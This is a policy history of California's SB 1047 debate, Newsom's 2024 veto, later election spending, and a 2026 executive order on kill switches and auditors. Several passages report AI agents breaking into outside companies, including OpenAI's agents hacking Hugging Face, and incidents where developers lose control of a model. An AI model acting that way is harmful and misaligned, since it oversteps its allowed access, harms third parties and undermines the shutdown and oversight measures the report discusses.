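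Elon Musk did not support every California law on AI. In December 2025 his company xAI sued the state over AB 2013, its law on disclosing training data. His support for SB 1047 seems to have come from worry about catastrophe rather than a general liking for regulation.

The endorsement did not win over many Republicans in the Assembly, where only two of the seventeen voted for the bill.

### What predicted a person's side better than party?

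The most obvious alternative to party or ideology is whether people believed AI might soon cause a catastrophe. This explains why Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the employees who signed the September statement supported the bill, and why Yann LeCun, who thought such fears were exaggerated, opposed it.

Believing that AI could cause human extinction was neither sufficient nor necessary for supporting SB 1047. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organized the statement. Fifteen months later, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, which the center had helped write. Their position was not necessarily inconsistent, since someone can believe in the danger and still prefer a federal law, as OpenAI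 said it did. By contrast, the comedian Adam Conover supported the bill while calling much of the talk about a robot uprising marketing.

Distrust of large companies better explains Conover's support for the bill. It also explains the support of the socialist magazines, the National Organization for Women and probably several of the unions. But many opponents distrusted large companies too. Andreessen Horowitz and several signers of the "Please Veto" letter believed the bill would help big companies shut out small ones.

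Of these two groups, the supporters worried about what a powerful company might do without a regulator, and the opponents worried that it might use a regulator to its own advantage. Lofgren and Eshoo shared the opponents' worry, though they were not libertarians and took large donations from the industry. A person's distrust of Google is therefore a poor guide to their view of SB 1047 unless we also know how much they trusted the state.

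Support for open development was a better guide to who opposed the bill, at least among programmers and academics. Jeremy Howard, Andrew Ng, Mozilla and the Berkeley professors who build open-source software all objected to its effect on open models. But Bengio and Lawrence Lessig also had long records of supporting open work, and both backed the bill. The main difference was that they thought some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. Musk, who also backed the bill, had released the weights of an xAI model in March 2024. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed but still opposed the bill.

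Financial stake explains the positions of investors and most of the large developers well, but not those of xAI and Anthropic, which would both have had to comply with the bill. It also doesn't explain why some AI company employees supported the bill, since many of them presumably owned shares in their employers. Alexander could not explain why Conway cared so much about opposing the bill, since Conway had some AI investments but no more than many other people.

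The stakes may also have been smaller than opponents claimed. Alexander reasoned that if the bill had threatened to devastate the industry, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft should have jumped after the veto. He found that they rose about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index.

Alexander allowed for investors having partly expected the veto. The day before, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If the law would have cut a company's value by a fraction *D*, its shares should already have fallen by about 0.33 × *D*, and the veto should have reversed that fall. A 30 percent loss would have produced an obvious jump of about 10 percent, but a 1 percent loss would have produced a rise of only a third of a percentage point, too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movement.

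So the test rules out a disaster for these companies but not a cost worth fighting over. One percent of Alphabet's value at the time, about $2 trillion, was $20 billion. Alexander also argued that harm to start-ups would have shown up in Nvidia's price, because Nvidia sells them chips. This argument is weaker, since a few giant companies buy most of Nvidia's AI chips.

None of these factors alone predicts who supported or opposed the bill. Among scientists and employees, the best predictor was whether they thought catastrophe was close and doubted that companies would prevent it on their own. Among companies and investors, it was usually what the bill would cost them, with exceptions at firms whose leaders were unusually worried about AI.

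Many politicians and celebrities had no settled view on either question and relied on people they trusted. Pelosi relied on Lofgren and Fei-Fei Li, and the Hollywood performers relied on employees of AI companies. This may be why the alliances looked so strange, since the experts did not disagree along party lines. But this explanation could be hindsight, because it is easy to find one that fits once everyone's position is known.

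### Should safety advocates have joined the left?

After the veto, some of the bill's supporters warned that the industry had made a mistake. They said SB 1047 was a mild bill by moderates friendly to Silicon Valley, and that opponents of technology would write the next one. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has close ties to effective altruism, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for one large bill. It would combine SB 1047 with rules on jobs, performers' rights, disinformation and other present harms.

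Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, thought this would be a serious mistake. He described safety advocates as mostly pro-science and wary of heavy state intervention in the economy, and called their movement a long-term friend of technological progress. He feared that if they allied with unions and campaigners against misinformation, they would become "just another generic left-wing cause". He was also worried that the plan might succeed, given how the public felt about AI and how eager politicians were to regulate it.

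Ball wanted safety advocates to work with people like him instead, on small, separate bills.

Alexander replied that allies do not have to agree about everything. He wrote that the United States and its European allies had worked with socialists they disliked to defeat the Nazis, and had remained capitalist democracies. He suggested comparing what Ball and the socialists could each offer and taking the better deal.

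He doubted that Ball could offer much. Supporters had already weakened SB 1047 considerably, and in his view the large technology companies had ignored the concessions and misrepresented the bill. He asked whether there was "some hidden group of opponents" who would have accepted a slightly weaker version, and said it was up to Ball to show that such a group existed.

Alexander also thought an alliance with the left had become more realistic. Socialists used to accuse safety advocates of advertising for AI companies, because warnings that AI could cause extinction made the technology sound impressive. SB 1047 had shown that safety advocates were willing to fight large companies. The two groups' concerns had also moved closer together. Around 2010, safety advocates could foresee little except a superintelligence escaping human control. By 2024 they also worried about terrorism, war between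 great powers and inequality.

Events over the next two years partly supported each of them. SB 53 was much closer to the small bills Ball wanted than to Wiblin's large one. Newsom signed it, and several developers welcomed it. So some opponents of SB 1047, most importantly the governor, would accept a weaker bill. Alexander could fairly answer that SB 53 was much weaker, not slightly weaker, since it left out the annual audits and the general duty to take reasonable care.

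The fight against a federal ban on state AI laws went more as Alexander had hoped. Artists' groups, children's advocates and safety organizations all opposed the ban. A broad alliance suits that kind of fight because its members only have to agree on what to stop. Writing a new law together is harder. By late 2026, safety advocates had won their main state laws with narrow bills rather than a large one like Wiblin's.

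### From state laws to election money

Most Republican leaders in Washington wanted to limit state AI laws during Trump's second term, but many other Republicans did not. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, with no Democratic votes. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, through an amendment led by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Congress failed to agree on another version that autumn, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

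Both sides also started spending heavily on elections. In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, and announced more than $100 million in funding. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Conway also contributed. It favors faster AI development and fewer restrictions, and it supports candidates from both parties.

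Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, founded Public First Action later in 2025 in response. It supports transparency rules for AI companies and limits on exports of advanced chips, and opposes federal attempts to override state laws. One of its allied super PACs supports Democrats, another Republicans, and a third both.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, when the group had raised nearly $50 million in all. Anthropic later said its donation could not fund election advertisements. The gift probably still helped, because it could pay for other work and leave more of the group's other money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million.

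By October 2026 the group and its super PACs had spent roughly the following amounts on congressional and other races.

| Races | Spending |
|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | $13.2 million |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California | $3.5 million |
| Four other Democrats | $2.8 million |
| Ten races involving Republicans | $7.4 million |

The group was evidently rewarding particular legislators rather than one party. Nearly three-quarters of its money went to Democrats, but most of that went to Bores and Wiener, who had both written state laws on frontier AI. The group spent more than twice as much in Republican races as on other Democrats. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target.

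Anthropic and OpenAI moved further apart politically after 2024. That year, Anthropic gave SB 1047 only measured support, and OpenAI opposed it in a letter. Two years later, Anthropic was a major donor to a group spending millions to support the bill's author, Wiener, while OpenAI's president was helping to fund the rival network. Wiener won Pelosi's seat in November.

Neither network relied on AI as a campaign issue. Public First Action ran an ad praising Blackburn for her work on children's online safety, and a super PAC funded by the technology industry ran ads about immigration enforcement. Campaigners choose subjects they expect to move voters, so this suggests opinions on frontier AI were not yet a strong sign of party loyalty.

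### Has the issue become more partisan?

Since SB 1047, national politicians have come to divide more along party lines over state AI laws. In 2024 the best-known members of Congress fighting the bill were Democrats. By November 2025 Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Ami Bera, who had all opposed it, were among dozens of Democrats defending state laws against Republican leaders, and Khanna later proposed a federal law stricter than SB 1047. Trump's executive order gave Republicans a reason to treat state regulation as a challenge to their president, and Democrats a reason to defend it even if they had doubts about a particular law.

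The change is mostly about who should make the rules, and it could reverse if Democrats regain the White House. Both parties remain divided on how strict the rules should be. Republican governors and senators helped stop the federal ban, and Democratic donors in the technology industry still oppose strong regulation. Both networks of super PACs have also funded candidates in each party.

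## Did the campaigns change the outcome?

Campaigners had two clear chances to change the outcome for SB 1047: the amendments that the Assembly Appropriations Committee promised on August 15, 2024, and Newsom's decision in September on whether to sign the bill. Opponents got much of what they wanted both times. The evidence that their letters influenced the amendments is good, since they had asked for several of the changes in writing. The evidence about the veto is weaker, because Newsom decided in private and his published reasons only partly match the opponents' arguments.

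Two years later, after AI agents broke into outside companies, he took up some of the ideas in the bill he had vetoed.

### Who got what in August

| Change to the bill | Who had asked for it or complained |
|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic asked for this in July; a coalition of think tanks had also criticized the division |
| No penalty of perjury | Y Combinator's founders, Andreessen Horowitz and Chamber of Progress had attacked it |
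| "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | Andreessen Horowitz and the think tanks had said that developers would have to prove or guarantee safety |
| Fewer penalties before any harm | Anthropic wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe |
| A $10 million threshold for fine-tuning | Open-source developers and Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the rules for modified models |

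Anthropic's influence is the easiest to trace. The company told Wiener in July what it wanted, the amendments included much of it, and Anthropic then gave the bill measured support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the final bill let the attorney general hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This was slightly broader than Anthropic had wanted, because an imminent threat could still lead to a lawsuit before any harm occurred.

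Even so, the fact that Anthropic requested a change before it was made doesn't quite prove that the request caused it. The Appropriations Committee considers what bills cost the state, and a new division would have needed staff and money, so the committee might have cut it without hearing from Anthropic. The suspense file process leaves no record of the committee's reasons. The narrower penalties are better evidence of Anthropic's influence, because they would have saved the state little.

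Wiener had rejected the claim that honest founders could go to jail, but he gave up the perjury penalty anyway. He may have decided it was not worth explaining the difference between a mistake and a lie to every worried founder. The change to "reasonable care" is harder to trace to any one letter. Many opponents had claimed that the old standard required certainty, though the bill's text ruled out that reading, and courts already used the new phrase in ordinary negligence cases.

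In early August, polling by AIPI, which supported the bill, found majority support for both the Frontier Model Division and early enforcement, but about two weeks later legislators removed the division and weakened early enforcement.

Opponents did not get the shutdown requirement or the yearly outside audits removed from the bill. Developers would also have had to show the attorney general the auditor's unredacted report on request, according to the text on LegiPlex, a site that compares drafts of bills.

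### Who changed position

Anthropic was the only prominent critic that clearly moved toward the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo, the AI Alliance and the eight organizations behind the August joint letter still opposed it. OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the committee vote, and Assembly member Jacqui Irwin switched from yes to no. By late August, much of the organized opposition objected to regulating model developers at all, so amending particular clauses was unlikely to change its position.

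Wiener's concessions still made sense if he was trying to reassure legislators or make a veto harder to justify. He also seems to have lost no important allies by making them. The four professors who had called the earlier version a "bare minimum" all signed the academics' letter supporting the amended bill in September.

The bill received 48 votes on the Assembly floor, seven more than it needed. It would have failed there without the amendments if they won over at least eight members, but no public record shows how members would have voted on the unamended bill.

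### Newsom's reasons and the opponents' letters

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with some of the opponents' arguments and rejected others.

| Opponents' argument | Newsom's message |
|---|---|
| The law should deal with misuse instead of development | Partly agreed |
| The science of AI safety is too young | Agreed that rules must follow evidence |
| The bill would harm innovation | Agreed that it might |
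| The dangers are hypothetical | Disagreed |
| Congress should make the rules | Disagreed, at least if Congress did nothing |
| The bill would harm open-weight models | Did not mention this |
| The bill would burden small companies | Did not mention this, but complained that the bill left out small models |

Newsom's complaint about deployment resembles the joint letter's complaint about regulating development, but he wanted a different kind of law. The eight organizations, Andrew Ng and Andreessen Horowitz wanted the law to deal with people who misuse AI. Newsom wanted it to consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which seem to be concerns about places like hospitals and banks more than about terrorists.

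One of the people Scott Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten thought Newsom wanted to regulate finished products. Under that approach, if OpenAI trained a model and a legal software company adapted it for paralegals, the software company would bear most of the responsibility for safety. Alexander objected that this would not work if al-Qaeda adapted the model.

Newsom also wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is misleading, because the developer's duties applied to the model as a whole. A developer would have written the same safety protocol whether its customers used the model for recipes or for surgery.

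Newsom's veto message most closely matches Lofgren's letter of August 7, in which she argued that federal guidance on testing did not exist yet. Newsom wrote that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing guidance, and that any solution needed "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But he disagreed with Lofgren, Pelosi and OpenAI about who should act, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, so the joint letter's claim that mass-casualty harms were entirely theoretical had evidently not persuaded him.

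The veto message does not mention harm to open-weight models, one of the opponents' most common worries. But on September 17, twelve days before the veto, Newsom told a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open source, and that he could not solve for everything. His views were therefore closer to the opponents' than the veto message alone suggests.

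### Did anyone ask him to cover small models?

Newsom's best-known objection was that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones it covered. Alexander wrote that nobody opposed SB 1047 for this reason. He recalled that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to companies rich enough to comply, and that supporters had gladly given them.

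Two of the opponents' letters came close to Newsom's argument. The early coalition of think tanks warned that large models would soon become cheap enough to fall outside the law, and Lofgren and Eshoo worried that the bill covered too few companies. Fei-Fei Li had also called the threshold arbitrary.

None of them asked for strict rules on small, specialized models. The think tanks wanted to show that the threshold was badly designed, not that the bill was too lenient. Newsom or his staff could have assembled the objection from these pieces or thought of it independently. Either way, the objection was politically convenient, because a governor who says a safety bill doesn't go far enough can veto it without seeming careless about safety.

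### Conway, Hoffman and other private appeals

Many supporters believed that Newsom's real reasons for the veto were personal and financial. Alexander focused on Ron Conway, a billionaire investor he described as one of Newsom's closest allies and biggest donors. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped organize the technology industry against the recall and gave $200,000 of his own money.

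Alexander wrote that Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill". He guessed that something similar "probably applies" to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Garry Tan of Y Combinator. His sources were anonymous supporters of the bill who wanted to tell their side of the story, though he also referred readers to a Politico article. Conway plausibly spoke to Newsom about the bill, but Alexander did not report what Conway said or when.

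Opponents also had paid access to the governor through Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyist Jason Kinney. But the bill's supporters included friends of Newsom as well, such as his donor J.J. Abrams and Mark Ruffalo, who, like Conway, had opposed the 2021 recall. If Newsom wanted to reward people who stood by him then, he had reason to favor both sides, though probably Conway's more.

Governor Newsom may have worried that the bill would drive AI companies out of California, even without pressure from donors. His veto message noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The supporters' polls did not outweigh whatever persuaded him. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, titled its response *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

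### Why timing and access are not proof

A similar argument followed Newsom's veto of AB 1064 in 2025. That bill would have kept companion chatbots away from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025), technology companies spent millions on lobbying that year and threatened to leave the state, and activists said the tactic appeared to have worked. Newsom said he shared the bill's goal but feared it would stop minors from using AI tools altogether.

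Newsom's two vetoes after heavy lobbying make it more likely that the lobbying influenced him, but he could also have vetoed both bills because he disliked broad limits on AI. Lobbyists also concentrate on decisions that are still open, so a meeting before a veto may have changed the governor's mind, confirmed a view he already held or made no difference.

Better evidence would have to show what Newsom intended before and after someone spoke to him. Dated drafts of the veto message could do this, especially alongside his calendar and his staff's recommendations. If his staff had advised him to sign and he decided on a veto the day after a call from Conway, that would be strong evidence of Conway's influence. A draft veto written before the call would be evidence against it. Testimony from someone present at the discussions would also help, particularly if that person had nothing to gain by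 giving it.

Lobbying disclosures are less useful for this purpose. Companies that hire lobbyists in California have to report what they spend and which bills they lobby on, but not what their lobbyists say. A donor who phones the governor as a friend generally doesn't have to report the call.

### The order of September 18, 2026

SB 53 did not require a kill switch, and the expert group Newsom appointed after the veto had avoided the subject. The idea came up again after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

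The hack also exposed a gap in SB 53. The law required companies to report only incidents involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that state officials did not think the hack met that threshold, and that Wiener thought Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

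Less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise him, with help from national experts, on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers;
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file;
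- requiring a kill switch and checking regularly that it works;
- making companies report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The evaluators and the kill switch resembled parts of SB 1047. But Newsom's order did not itself require any company to install a kill switch, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

Newsom said events had prompted him to act. "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," he told Politico, in an interview reposted as California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026). He also cited the Trump administration's inaction. In the order, he added apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and calls from within the industry for stricter rules.

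His explanation, like his veto message, deserves some caution. Blaming new events allowed him to change direction without admitting the veto had been a mistake. In the order, he listed his main actions on AI since 2023 but left out the veto of SB 1047. He repeated the figure of 32 leading AI companies, this time to introduce plans for regulating them more strictly.

Other things had changed too. In 2024, signing the bill would have meant defying OpenAI, Google and Meta, but by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to accept outside monitoring. Newsom was about to leave office, and reporters expected him to run for president against a party that opposed most regulation of AI.

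The hacks are still the best explanation for the timing. Supporters had argued for a shutdown requirement in 2024 with letters, polls and thousands of phone calls, but it took a real loss of control to make Newsom reconsider it. Officials then had a plan to return to, because Wiener and the sponsors had already put shutdowns and outside audits into a bill that both houses passed. Wiener told CalMatters he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

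### What the agencies delivered

Newsom published the recommendations on November 18, two days after they were due at his office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) named the four outside advisers as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The details in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* show that the recommendations went well beyond SB 1047.

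| | SB 1047, final version | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own protocols | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | One audit a year | Testing throughout training, development and deployment, by auditors the state licenses |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | Developers must demonstrate this, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
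| AI that designs AI | No limit | The state can impose limits |
| CalCompute | No money yet | A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors |

The agencies also wanted companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

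These proposals only partly addressed Newsom's reasons for the veto. His office said the minimum standards would apply to all AI developers, which partly answered his complaint that SB 1047 left out small models. But the recommendations dealt only with catastrophic risk. In 2024 he had criticized SB 1047 for not considering whether a system involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and the new plan did not cover automated discrimination, lost jobs or harm to children either. Its authors responded that a system of trusted auditors would make those harms easier to test for later, CalMatters reported.

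### No special session by early December

The recommendations needed legislation, and Newsom had been talking about a special session since September. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reported that he still left that possibility open on September 30. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that after he published the recommendations, the auditing nonprofit AVERI urged him to call a session or use his existing powers. That story came from the governor's office and lists many supporters, so it doesn't show what critics thought.

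A new grassroots campaign also asked Californians to make three phone calls, which it said would take about five minutes. The organizers used the campaign's website, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, to ask for an immediate cap on automated AI research, although the state's experts had recommended only the power to impose one later.

Newsom said in late November that he was ready for a session if legislative leaders were willing. In KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), he said it would be better to act on AI within 30 days than to wait for his successor to act, which he thought would take another five or six months.

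By December 2, Newsom had not called a special session. Legislative expert Chris Micheli thought he was unlikely to, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026). The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on December 7 and then recess until January 4, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but lawmakers will need new bills because all bills pending from the previous session died on November 30.
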